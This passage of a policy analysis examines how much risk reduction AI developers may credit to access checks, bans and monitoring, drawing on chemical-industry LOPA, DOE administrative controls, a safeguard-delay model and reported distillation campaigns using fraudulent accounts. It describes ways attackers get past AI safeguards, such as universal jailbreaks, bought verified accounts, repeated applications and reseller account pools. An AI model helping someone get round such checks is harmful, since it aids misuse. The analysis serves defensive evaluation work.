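Lay and colleagues also cite a European exercise in which seven well-qualified teams assessed the same hypothetical ammonia store. Their estimates of frequency and consequences typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which is much larger than the factor of ten at stake in crediting one operator. The officials concluded that companies should be sceptical of procedural safeguards and audit them rigorously, but they did not call for zero credit. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* reports that many abuses of the method are now ingrained across the chemical industry.

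### Specific administrative controls at US nuclear sites

The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons facilities, has a separate category for procedures that a safety analysis relies on. It created the category after a federal oversight board complained in 2002 that some sites were using procedures for safety functions as important as those of major equipment, often without the same assurance that they would work. The board wanted the department to set requirements for designing these procedures, writing them into operating limits, training staff, rechecking the procedures periodically and investigating failures. The department's *DOE Requirements and Guidance Use of Administrative Controls for Specific Safety Functions* (2003) acknowledged that its guidance had not anticipated such heavy use of procedures.

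The result was the "specific administrative control", a procedure that prevents or limits a particular accident and is important enough that equipment doing the same job would need a formal safety classification. A typical example is a limit on how much plutonium a building may hold, because equipment can't normally enforce it.

The current standard, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Specific Administrative Controls* (2016), known as DOE-STD-1186, puts administrative controls at the bottom of its order of preference, below every kind of equipment. A site that wants to rely on one should:

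- explain why equipment can't reasonably do the job
- link the procedure to a specific accident and describe exactly what people must do
- evaluate whether they can do it, considering the clarity of the instructions, the difficulty of the task, the stress involved, and the time available to act and to recover from mistakes
- identify any equipment the procedure depends on
- train the people who will carry it out, and have a different qualified person verify their work
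- test the procedure before operations begin and periodically afterwards, using testers who did not write it
- report and investigate violations.

A general safety programme does not qualify because it has no specific function that an analyst could credit, but a step within it can qualify if the site analyses that step separately.

Compliance was still patchy two decades after the category was created. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Specific Administrative Controls for Nuclear Safety* (2024) examined 91 of these controls at eight locations. For 43 of them (47 percent), the safety documents did not meet the department's rules on format and content, although in many cases the missing information was elsewhere in the analysis. More seriously, 29 of the 61 ordinary administrative controls reviewed (48 percent) had wrongly received credit for reducing risk. At five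 of the eight locations, contractors did not periodically check that the credited procedures performed their safety function.

The assessors found no imminent danger, and staff knew how to carry out the procedures. But several accident analyses had underestimated the risk. In the worst case, removing the improper credit would have raised the estimated radiation dose to workers to thousands of rem above the limit used in the analysis. The assessors had picked the eight locations partly because earlier reviews raised concerns, so the percentages may be higher than the average across all sites. The department had never made the standard mandatory for these facilities, so contractors could choose which parts to use. An AI regulator that copied the conditions but left them optional could expect similar problems.

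### Applying the conditions to an AI access procedure

Suppose a developer offers approved laboratories a version of its model that answers advanced questions about viruses. An attacker poses as a laboratory and applies for access. A reviewer checks the applicant's identity, phones the institution and judges whether the stated purpose makes sense.

The credit would apply only to the reviewer's check in this scenario, not to the developer's whole KYC programme. The developer would also have to explain why a technical control can't serve the same purpose. It may be able to if legitimate users and attackers ask the same questions, as they do in security research. But if the developer could remove the dangerous knowledge without making the model useless to the laboratories, it should do that first.

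An independent reviewer can't be the salesperson who recruited the customer, or anyone else who earns a bonus when the application is approved. Two checks that rely on the same passport scan count as one. If the reviewer who approved the account later handles its misuse alerts, the analyst should not credit that person a second time for catching a mistaken approval.

A check is capable if it could expose an impostor. Phoning the number on the application could not, because the attacker chose that number. Whether closing an account stops an attack depends mainly on timing. If the attack takes three weeks of help from the model and staff close accounts within two days of an alert, they can probably interrupt it. If the attacker needs only one answer, closing the account the next morning is too late, however reliably staff do it.

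Keeping the check working means training reviewers, covering for absences, updating the instructions as forgeries improve, and maintaining the identity-checking software. It also means re-checking approved customers, because laboratories close and staff leave with passwords that still work.

To validate the review process, the developer could submit unannounced test applications under false identities at different times and record how many the reviewers approve. Counting completed checks instead would repeat the mistake at the chlorine facility, where operators knew they had pressed the button but not whether the valve had closed. The test applications should be mixed in with genuine ones, since a reviewer who knows a test is under way can pass it by refusing everyone. Someone outside the review team would also audit a sample of the records much larger than 1 percent.

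If the check met every condition and received the standard multiplier of 0.1, the uplift in the earlier hypothetical example would fall from USD 60 million to USD 6 million, a credit of USD 54 million.

The process industry's rules would not allow that much credit just for passing a checklist. Vetting an applicant often involves several people, and a reviewer who approves an impostor usually gets no sign that anything went wrong. Under the screening rules of Bridges and colleagues, either condition rules out assuming 0.1 on expert judgement, so the developer would need a calculation or test results.

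### Where an attacker differs from an accident

Wyss's objection that attackers respond to safeguards applies to LOPA too, because the method treats the initiating event as largely a matter of chance, while attackers can choose when to act. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 5 percent of malicious applicants in a normal week and 50 percent in the week of a big product launch, when they are rushed. If one week in ten is a launch week, the average is 9.5 percent, which is low enough for the standard credit, but an attacker who waits for a launch has a 50 percent chance of approval. A tenfold increase is plausible, since Bridges and colleagues use a multiplier of ten for a task with barely enough time.

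Attackers can also reapply after a refusal. If a reviewer misses one malicious application in ten at random, an attacker who applies ten times under different names has a 65 percent chance of at least one approval. In LOPA terms, each refusal adds another initiating event, so the analyst can no longer treat the frequency and the failure probability as independent and simply multiply them. Blocking repeat applications would help only if the developer can tell that the ten names belong to one person.

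Human error rates are even less useful here because they measure how faithfully a reviewer carries out a check, not how well the check separates attackers from customers. A reviewer might complete 999 out of 1,000 checklist items correctly and still approve a skilled impostor because every document looked genuine. Error rates also don't cover the less ordinary case of a reviewer who takes a bribe, since they describe people who are trying to follow the procedure.

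LOPA partly addresses this problem, because Bridges and colleagues do not allow credit for a response that requires someone to diagnose a novel fault. An attacker with time and money can prepare a cover story that no reviewer has seen before, which is about the closest equivalent to a novel fault in an access procedure. Following the chemical industry's rules strictly would therefore mean no credit against the most capable attackers, at least until a red team had tried to get past the reviewers with new stories. An opportunist who uses a stolen credit card and a made-up company is a more familiar problem, and much more like a known alarm.

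### What carries over

The entry conditions still apply when the threat is deliberate misuse, because none of them depends on accidents happening by chance. An access check that nobody maintains or tests is no better against an attacker than an untested valve is against a leak. The rule against counting a person or team twice also still applies, and arguably matters more, because an attacker can look for the one colleague whom everybody else trusts. The practice of withdrawing credit when the drills lapse or the results get worse applies too.

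The 0.1 figure is not justified as a default, because it came from operators answering alarms and is not evidence of how often a reviewer recognises a liar. It could still serve as a cap, so that no single procedure could be credited with removing more than 90 percent of the uplift, however well it performed in tests. The cap would be a policy choice, justified by the difference between test applicants and real attackers, just as plant engineers allow for the difference between drills and emergencies.

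With such a cap, a single procedure would leave at least 10 percent exposure, so a developer would need at least one more layer to meet the illustrative 1.5 percent target of Anterola and colleagues. Two procedures would leave 1 percent if they were independent. But if 5 percent of attackers could buy an approved account that gets them past both, about 6 percent would get through, four times the target.

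The all-or-nothing rule is harder to defend. In a chemical plant, a human layer with a failure probability of 0.12 gets no credit, which is tolerable because the company can usually add equipment instead. For access checks, the same rule would give a procedure that stops 88 percent of malicious applicants no more credit than one that stops nobody. A developer could use the fixed conditions to decide whether a check deserves any credit and the cap to limit how much, but it has to set the amount within that limit by testing the check against people who are trying to get through.

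## The case for crediting only measured effects

The third position is to credit a control with whatever risk reduction it has been shown to cause, which could be more than a 90 percent cap would allow, or nothing. The same test applies to identity checks and content filters, so it matters much less whether a control is administrative or technical. The drawback is that the test needs data on how attackers fare against the control, and little of it is public.

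Two published models show how such data could feed into a risk estimate. One estimates how much longer an attack takes when a control is in place. The other treats controls as a limit on exposure and estimates how much AI-enabled harm remains once a developer restricts access. Both have so far used invented or assumed numbers for access controls, so they show what a developer would have to measure but not yet how large the credit should be.

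### What counts as a measured effect

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, sets four levels of assurance for a control. At the first level, the control merely exists. At the second, someone has reviewed its design. At the third, tests have shown that it works when challenged, and at the fourth, an independent party has confirmed the results. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, a risk estimate may rely only on controls at the third level or above.

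The most direct measurement compares the same attack with the control on and off. In an invented example from Srivastava, harm follows in 12 of 40 trials without the control (30 percent) and in 1 of 80 with it (1.25 percent), which suggests that the control removes about 96 percent of the harm. But with so few trials, both rates are uncertain. At the least favourable end of each margin of error, the control leaves 41 percent of the harm in place, so the credit falls to 59 percent.

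Without an identity check, everyone gets in, so this experiment only needs to measure how often the check refuses test applications. That refusal rate is just the first input to an estimate of harm, because test applications cannot show what refused attackers do next.

A companion framework for business AI projects turns the principle into a formula. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, calculates the credit as:

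Credit = the lower of (designed effect, lowest effect consistent with the tests) × transfer ratio

The transfer ratio, which is at most one, adjusts for differences between test conditions and real use. Suppose a developer designs an identity check to stop 95 percent of impostors, the tests support a figure of at least 80 percent, and the transfer ratio is 0.85. The credit is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68 percent. A developer's unsupported report receives no credit. Tests cannot measure what abuse is worth to the offender, so deterrence receives credit only if the developer can justify its assumptions about that value and tests show that detection is likely enough to make abuse unprofitable.

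Scale is one reason a test result may not transfer. The same framework gives a hypothetical example of a team that can review 600 refund requests a day and catches 85 percent of the bad ones it reviews. At 300 requests a day, the team reviews them all. At 1,644 a day, it reviews little more than a third, and the share of all bad requests it catches falls to 31 percent. A vetting team that does well with a few hundred pilot customers could lose most of its effect in the same way after a wider launch, unless the developer hires more reviewers or makes applicants wait.

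### Delay as the measure of a safeguard

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025), written with MIT and two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and MATS, introduces a model that turns the results of safeguard tests into an estimate of risk. The model is part of an example safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In the example, a hypothetical developer worries mainly that novices will use its AI assistant to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

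In the model, such a project takes a long time, and many people give up before they finish. Unrestricted AI shortens the project, so more of them finish. Safeguards lengthen it again. An attacker who would persist for 15 weeks succeeds if the work takes 12 weeks but not if it takes 18.

In the model's equation, this becomes an average over all the attackers:

Risk per year = attempts per year × harm per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

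The function f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers persist, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* weeks succeeds. The integral weights the chance of success at each length of attempt by how common that length is. Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts, the harm and f(t).

The developer needs three versions of p(t): one for attackers without AI, one for attackers with unrestricted AI and one for attackers who face the safeguards. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded AI minus the risk without AI. Experts estimate the first curve directly and use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate the second. The third comes from shifting the second to the right:

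p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker has completed and Q is the number completed per week when the AI answers freely. E(r) is the extra time it takes to get around the safeguards for those *r* requests. Suppose an attack needs 120 requests at ten a week, and the safeguards delay the attacker by six weeks. The attacker is then as likely to have succeeded after 18 weeks as an unrestricted attacker would be after 12.

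The printed formula for the risk without AI appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for unrestricted AI instead of the separate curve that the safety case defines for attackers without AI. Safeguards only add time, so the risk with safeguards can't exceed the risk with unrestricted AI. Subtracting the second from the first would therefore never give an uplift above zero, and every safeguarded model would look harmless.

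### The ban evaluation

A red team measures most of the delay by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long it takes. The team consists of contractors, who should own no shares in the developer, and participants in a public bounty programme. Both are paid for getting past the safeguards. They have at least the resources of a novice attacker, including other AI models and a cash budget, and may start with whichever requests are easiest. A real attacker would usually have to make the requests in the order the project requires, so the test should, if anything, understate the delay.

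This main test does not cover account bans. AISI says that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so developers can test them separately and combine the results. A "ban evaluation" estimates how much time bans and KYC checks add. It uses a red team with similar skills and incentives, and experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

Bans and identity checks should be evaluated together because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose an attacker loses four accounts during a project and needs three and a half days to get each replacement through the identity check. The bans and the check then add two weeks to the project. Without the check, a new account might take ten minutes to open, so the four bans would add less than an hour. If the attacker were never banned, they would have to pass the check only once.

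The experts' adjustment may matter more than the test. If an attacker could buy an already verified account in half a day, four bans would add two days instead of two weeks. Hired testers can't use stolen passports or hijacked accounts, so the test measures only the legal routes, and experts have to estimate the delay for the criminal ones. Someone already planning a biological attack would hardly be deterred by having to break the law to get an account. The resulting credit is therefore partly measured and partly estimated, and the developer should publish the delay both before and after the experts' adjustment.

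### How much a two-week delay is worth

In an invented case, attackers persist for eight weeks on average, and the chance of lasting at least *t* weeks is e^(−t/8), an exponential distribution. Attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success causes USD 100 million of harm. An attempt succeeds if the attacker lasts long enough to finish, which takes 24 weeks without AI and 12 weeks with unrestricted AI. Refusal training, filters and other safeguards add four weeks, and bans with identity checks add two more.

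| | Weeks needed | Attackers who last long enough | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 5.0% | USD 50m |
| Unrestricted AI | 12 | 22.3% | USD 223m |
| AI with the other safeguards | 16 | 13.5% | USD 135m |
| AI with the other safeguards and bans | 18 | 10.5% | USD 105m |

Crediting the bans reduces expected harm by USD 30 million, or a further 22 percent. The same credit reduces the uplift from USD 85 million to USD 55 million, or by 35 percent. Both percentages are correct, so a developer that publishes one of them has to state which total it refers to.

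The result depends heavily on how patient the attackers are:

| Average persistence | Attackers who last 16 weeks | Attackers who last 18 weeks | Reduction from bans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.03% | 0.01% | 63% | USD 0.2m |
| 8 weeks | 13.5% | 10.5% | 22% | USD 30m |
| 52 weeks | 73.5% | 70.7% | 4% | USD 28m |

Bans remove most of the risk from impatient attackers, but that risk was already close to zero. They remove only 4 percent of the risk from attackers who persist for a year on average, although the credit in dollars is nearly the same as in the middle case. This supports part of the sceptics' argument, since a delay is a poor defence against people determined to cause mass harm. It also shows why the credit should not be zero if the delay is real.

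The effect of bans also depends on how persistence varies among attackers, even when the average is the same. Suppose 90 percent of attackers persist for an average of four weeks and the other 10 percent for an average of 44. The average is still eight weeks, but most of the people who last 16 weeks now come from the patient group, and the reduction from bans drops from 22 percent to 11 percent. Nobody can observe persistence in a test, because paid red-teamers stop when the contract ends, so the developer can measure how long a ban delays someone but has to estimate how many attackers the delay would defeat.

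### The model's assumptions

The safety case lists six main assumptions and concedes that some are false, while maintaining that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk:

1. A novice needs at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
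4. AI changes the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but spend longer on them.
6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more.

The second assumption, that the number of attempts is fixed, may understate the effect of access controls. An identity check might deter some people from trying at all, but under this assumption it can be credited only for people who try and then run out of patience.

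The third and fifth assumptions can be wrong in the other direction. Criminals who find a supplier of verified accounts can tell others, so a control that delays one attacker may not delay the next. Someone who loses an account may also take their remaining questions to another company's model. If that model answers freely, the ban adds only the time needed to switch. To account for this, a developer could let the red team use competing models, as the rules of the main evaluation already permit, and count an answer from any source as a success.

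The approach suits slow attacks best. The researchers acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify if a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. They also call the uplift model a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

### Correcting the estimate within a month

A measurement can go out of date after release, when far more people look for ways around the safeguards. The hypothetical developer's policy is therefore to release the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, keep testing the safeguards while the model is in use, and correct the problem within one month if the tests predict that risk will exceed the threshold. The correction can be a better safeguard or, in an extreme case, tighter limits on access.

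The researchers simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any harmful request. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their projects, so a one-month response was fast enough. They call the choice of one month arbitrary, and a threat that takes only days would need a much quicker response.

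The same rule could apply to a ban credit. In the worked example, a reliable market in verified accounts would eliminate the two-week delay and raise expected harm from USD 105 million to USD 135 million a year. To keep claiming the lower figure, the developer would have to notice the market and respond. The market would be harder to notice than a jailbreak, which a tester can try directly. Testing a stolen account may involve a crime, so the developer would probably need to rely on investigators or reports from its own fraud team.

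The developer's response is also a procedure, but the safety case applies a lower standard to it than to technical safeguards. The evidence that the developer will act within a month is the developer's own policy of doing so. The researchers suggest that developers practise with drills, but they don't include drill results in the argument. Under a strict reading of the third position, they would have to, just as chemical plants have to time operators' responses to an alarm before claiming credit for them.

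### Exposure factors

The uplift model covers one type of attack in detail, whereas Anterola and colleagues estimate cyber harm for every kind of attacker under five release conditions, from open weights to staff-only use. Public access is the reference, with an exposure factor of one, and staff-only use has a factor close to zero. They assign open weights a factor of two because users can copy the model, modify it and remove its safeguards.

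Each factor combines five terms:

Exposure factor = A × C × T × D + L

- A is actor access, the share of attackers who can get to the model.
- C is capability retention, how much of the model's ability they can still use.
- T is throughput, how much work they can get out of it.
- D is detection failure, the chance that nobody notices the misuse.
- L is leakage, exposure that the other four terms do not reduce.

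Suppose vetting admits one attacker in ten (A = 0.1), those admitted keep 90 percent of the model's capability, usage limits halve what they can do, and monitoring misses one in five. With no leakage, the factor is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.009, and halving A would halve it. If leakage is 0.01, perhaps because some attackers use hijacked accounts, the factor rises to 0.019, and halving A lowers it by only about a quarter.

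Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm under public access by dividing USD 500 billion of yearly cybercrime among ten types of attack, then estimating how many extra attempts AI would make possible and how often those would succeed. For ransomware against large companies, for instance, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10 percent more with it. They assume 60 percent of the extra attempts succeed and cause USD 4 million of harm each, which adds USD 12 billion a year. They base the calculation on the capabilities of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026.

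They sort attackers into five tiers of skill. The last column below comes from raising one factor, with the other four held fixed, until harm under vetted access reaches USD 1 billion.

| Actor tier and typical attacks | AI-enabled harm, public access (USD bn) | Exposure factor, vetted access | Harm, vetted access (USD bn) | Factor at which the total reaches USD 1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: phishing, common malware | 26.4 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
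| 2: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 23.3 | 0.005 | 0.116 | 0.034 |
| 3: ransomware and data theft at large firms | 18.0 | 0.009 | 0.162 | 0.047 |
| 4: unknown software flaws, supply-chain attacks | 0.24 | 0.045 | 0.011 | not reached |
| 5: critical infrastructure, national-scale attacks | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.001 | not reached |
| Total | 67.9 | | 0.32 | |

The earlier target of 1.5 percent follows from the first total. If public access causes USD 67.9 billion of added harm a year and the limit is USD 1 billion, the highest acceptable factor is 1 ÷ 67.9, or 0.0147. For a limit of USD 500 million, it would be half that. The USD 1 billion threshold in SB-53 refers to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. They therefore treat it as a rough reference point, not as a test of whether the law applies.

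On these figures, vetted access leaves about 0.5 percent of the harm, a third of what the target allows. But Anterola and colleagues describe the factors as "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting assumptions, with no source. Replacing these assumptions would take data on fake documents, jailbreaks, wrongly approved applicants, hijacked accounts and the security of the model's weights. Some of this data may not be public.

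The estimates also depend on the baseline, which is uncertain. If global cybercrime costs USD 100 billion a year, public access adds USD 13.6 billion in harm and the target factor is about 7 percent. If it costs USD 1 trillion, the added harm is USD 135.8 billion and the target factor is about 0.7 percent. The added harm exceeds the benchmark across this range, and Anterola and colleagues limit their strong claims to that finding.

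### What the verdict on vetted access rests on

Harm under vetted access would reach the USD 1 billion benchmark if every factor were a little over three times too low. An error in a single factor could also be enough. The third tier has the smallest margin for error, since a factor of about 0.047, five times the assumed value, would bring the total to the benchmark. At that level, the checks would let through just under 5 percent of the exposure under public access. This tier consists of organised criminals who attack large companies, and they can probably afford a front company or a stolen account, so a factor of 5 percent is easy to imagine. Finding out whether real checks do better requires field evidence about who gets past them.

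The multiplication in the formula could hide an error of this size. Multiplying A by D is accurate only if attackers who pass vetting are no better than others at avoiding detection. A convincing cover story may help with both, because the reviewer and the monitor both expect a security company to ask about attacks. Srivastava recommends using a range unless tests show that two controls fail independently. For controls that fail 10 percent and 20 percent of the time, multiplying gives a 2 percent chance that both fail, but the true figure could be as high as 10 percent.

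A and D have the same values here as in the invented breakdown of the third tier's factor. If monitoring misses every attacker who gets past vetting, the factor rises from 0.009 to 0.045, and total harm under vetted access rises from USD 0.32 billion to USD 0.96 billion. This common-cause failure would use up nearly all the margin, even if vetting and monitoring each failed as often as before.

The estimate of third-tier harm under public access may instead be too high. Anterola and colleagues use a 60 percent success rate, based on Mythos Preview completing a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs. Multiplying estimates for the individual steps of an attack gives 8.4 percent, and they leave the sevenfold gap unresolved. With the lower figure, third-tier harm under public access would be about USD 2.5 billion, and the tier's factor could rise to about a third before the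 total reached USD 1 billion.

Errors in the top two tiers barely affect the result. If vetted access gave those attackers everything that public access does, the total would still be only about USD 0.55 billion. This is because the model assumes that AI at this level gives them very little extra help, so there is little harm to prevent, and not because vetting stops them. If AI-assisted attempts in the fourth tier succeeded as often as the tier's existing attacks do, its harm under public access would rise from USD 0.24 billion to USD 3 billion, and its exposure factor would then substantially affect the total.

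For the top tier, A is close to one, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. The assumed factor is still 0.090, a 91 percent reduction, so almost all of the reduction must come from the other terms, such as monitoring and usage limits. An analyst who credited the whole reduction to the identity check would be assuming that it stops most top-tier attackers, when the value of A implies that nearly all of them pass.

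### Dividing the credit among several controls

Anterola and colleagues do not publish values for each term, but their figures allow a rough separation. For the lowest tier, A is 0.01 and the factor is 0.001, so the other terms reduce exposure about tenfold, as they do in the top tier. If the same is true of the tiers in between and leakage is negligible, vetting alone would leave roughly USD 3 billion of harm, and the other controls alone would leave between USD 6 billion and USD 7 billion. Neither would meet the benchmark alone, though the combination does.

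The credit for vetting then depends on when the analyst adds it to the calculation. Vetting removes about USD 65 billion if it is added first and about USD 6 billion if it is added last. Order also matters in the smaller example with bans, which are credited with USD 49 million if they come first but USD 30 million if the other safeguards are already in place. Crediting bans and the other safeguards with what each would prevent alone gives a total of USD 137 million, but together they prevent only USD 118 million.

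A developer deciding whether to keep a control should look at the extra reduction it provides when the other controls are working, which is USD 6 billion for vetting and USD 30 million for bans. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release should look mainly at the controls' combined effect, and counting that effect only once matters more than dividing it among the controls.

Real tests can go wrong in the same way. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested six combinations of AI biology assistants and added filters, comparing how often each blocked risky requests and similar harmless ones. Two combinations passed. In both, the AI provider's own refusals had already produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between the block rates for risky and harmless requests. Adding the filters narrowed the gap by 4.3 points in one and left it unchanged in the other. Anyone who looked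 only at the final refusals would have credited the filters with a gap that the provider's refusals had produced.

Mahato studied technical safeguards on benchmark questions and did not measure any reduction in biological risk. Counting the people an access check rejects does not measure a reduction in risk either. If reviewers turn away 50 impostors, the model's own refusals might have stopped some or all of them anyway. The developer could test this by giving a red team approved accounts and seeing how far the testers get. If the model still refuses everything dangerous, the check has prevented little additional harm.

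Under the rough separation, the assumed values of A in the bottom three tiers are all below 0.1, so capping the credit for vetting at 90 percent would raise each of them to 0.1. Estimated harm under vetted access would more than double, from USD 0.32 billion to about USD 0.7 billion, but would stay under the benchmark. In this model, the cap therefore adds caution without changing the conclusion, and a developer that wanted to claim the lower figure could be asked for strong evidence first.

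### When nobody has measured the control

Most developers would have to start without a measured effect for their access checks. In this situation, Srivastava requires the analyst to either report an upper bound on the remaining risk or state that no estimate is possible, and never to silently enter zero. For an untested identity check, the safest upper bound comes from assuming that the check stops nobody. The third position therefore gives the same answer as the first until somebody runs a test. After that, only the third position lets a developer claim credit for improving its checks.

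Under *R-BED*, the credit would also apply only to a particular configuration of a system, and a major change to something the evidence depends on could require a new test or cancel the credit. For an access check, such a change could be a new identity-verification supplier, a larger customer base or better tools for forging documents. *R-BED* is an untested proposal, and its schedule of which changes cancel which evidence is only illustrative. Still, a credit that can lapse is easier to defend than one that stays in the estimate because nobody has revisited it.

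Crediting only measured effects biases estimates towards effects that are easy to test. A developer can count how many fake applicants its reviewers approve, but not how many real attackers never applied because they expected a check. An estimate based only on the first number will tend to understate how well access controls work against people who are easily put off. It is more likely to overstate how well they work against determined attackers, who can use stolen accounts and other criminal methods that the testers could not try. Determined attackers should therefore get a separate estimate, with little or no credit for the check until there is evidence that it stops people like them.

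## Whether access checks keep out the people who drive the risk

Crediting an access check with reducing risk means assuming that the attackers it turns away would have caused a large share of the harm. By late 2026, AI companies and journalists had published enough about fake accounts, stolen credentials and one leaked model to partly test that assumption. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who got in and were later noticed. It shows which kinds of attacker get past which kinds of check, but nobody can calculate a pass rate from it without a count of the attackers who failed or stayed hidden.

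### What vetted-access schemes check and unlock

Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, is OpenAI's scheme for cybersecurity work. Its principle, set out in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), is that defenders should get advanced capabilities widely, but access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

Applicants must work on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI weighs their identity, the intended use, the risk and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Approved customers may not resell or share their access. Individuals must pass the identity check, have a paid plan and store their passkey on a physical security key. According to OpenAI's help page, existing members had until 1 October 2026 to register a key, a month later than the deadline Biometric Update reported.

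| Approval | What it unlocks |
|---|---|
| None | OpenAI's general models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals of security work on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra as well, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model |
| Daybreak Red plus approval for the model | GPT-6 Cyber, from approved network addresses only |

Approved users still face some safeguards, and OpenAI can block a request that looks offensive or send it to another model.

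In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. But David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of employees probably had access.

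Vetted access gives a capability to some people and withholds it from others, so its credit in a risk estimate depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Vetting lowers the risk if OpenAI would have reduced refusals for everybody, but raises it if OpenAI would have kept the standard safeguards for everybody, because an attacker with an approved account now meets fewer refusals. The exposure factors of Anterola and colleagues use public access as the reference, which is the comparison more favourable to vetting. Defenders who find and fix flaws may also reduce harm, but that separate effect needs its own evidence.

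The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their holders to reapply. To credit the check for that period, an analyst would need to know how many accounts the fault let through and for how long.

### Why verify the user instead of reading the request

The theoretical case for these schemes is that it is easier for an attacker to invent a reason for a request than to invent an institution that will vouch for it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from the fact that a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question. Deleting the knowledge from the model denies it to both. Refusal training and filters can consider context, but they infer it from the text of the request, which the attacker writes.

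Wybitul therefore proposes three steps:

1. Define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and train a classifier to recognise output that belongs to them.
2. When the model starts to produce such output, check whether the user holds the credential that the category requires.
3. Answer verified users and keep a log, refuse the others and tell them which credential they need, and log borderline cases more closely.

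The first version would have only two tiers. Users would need no credential for everyday questions. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, they would need an organisational email address and an authorised representative to confirm their affiliation. A third party would do the verification. The model would still refuse plainly harmful requests from everyone.

The criticism of filters is sound, but the claim that credentials are hard to fake is an assumption. Wybitul tests no verification method and leaves the choice of one to later work. The proposal is also meant to stop attackers who break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. This works only if the classifier puts those questions in a restricted category, because otherwise the user never has to show a credential.

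A more basic problem is that even a genuine affiliation can be a poor guide to the danger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research, including work on making chikungunya virus more transmissible. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't allege that they meant harm. It worried about where the work might lead, given the links to military or state-supported research. An affiliation check would probably have confirmed that the users were who they said they were. Anthropic's own rules barred them because they worked in regions where it doesn't offer Claude, its family of models.

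Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of people, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such an employee could give a reviewer their real name and employer and honestly describe their purpose. The reviewer would have to judge the institution to refuse that application.

Despite this, Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion as Wybitul. Its filters let two projects on toxins and venoms proceed largely unimpeded, because the same work could lead to medicines. The company now thinks that only trusted-user programmes can offer advanced biological capabilities safely. That is a good reason to add an access check to a filter, but an analyst can't infer from it how many dangerous users the check would stop.

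### Fraudulent accounts on an industrial scale

The largest body of field evidence comes from distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. Developers legitimately distil their own models, but Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that wants to copy Claude's abilities has to get accounts it isn't entitled to. Copying a model doesn't directly injure anyone, but these attempts show how well-funded organisations fare against account controls.

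Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, attributes more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September the campaigns were much bigger. Anthropic then reported activity by seven laboratories, with these figures for five of them:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
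|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

Bans interrupted the largest campaign only briefly, because the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed Alibaba's first. According to Anthropic, a single reseller network in the earlier wave ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that the company banned.

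These accounts had all passed whatever checks Anthropic applied when they opened. Anthropic identified them by their later behaviour. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Technical data on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and matched its timing to the company's product plans. Any credit for stopping these campaigns therefore belongs mostly to monitoring, since the sign-up checks had failed to keep the accounts out.

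Vetted access programmes give approved researchers something extra, which also gives impostors a reason to pose as researchers. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, programmes for start-ups and programmes for security researchers. It has since tightened verification for all three.

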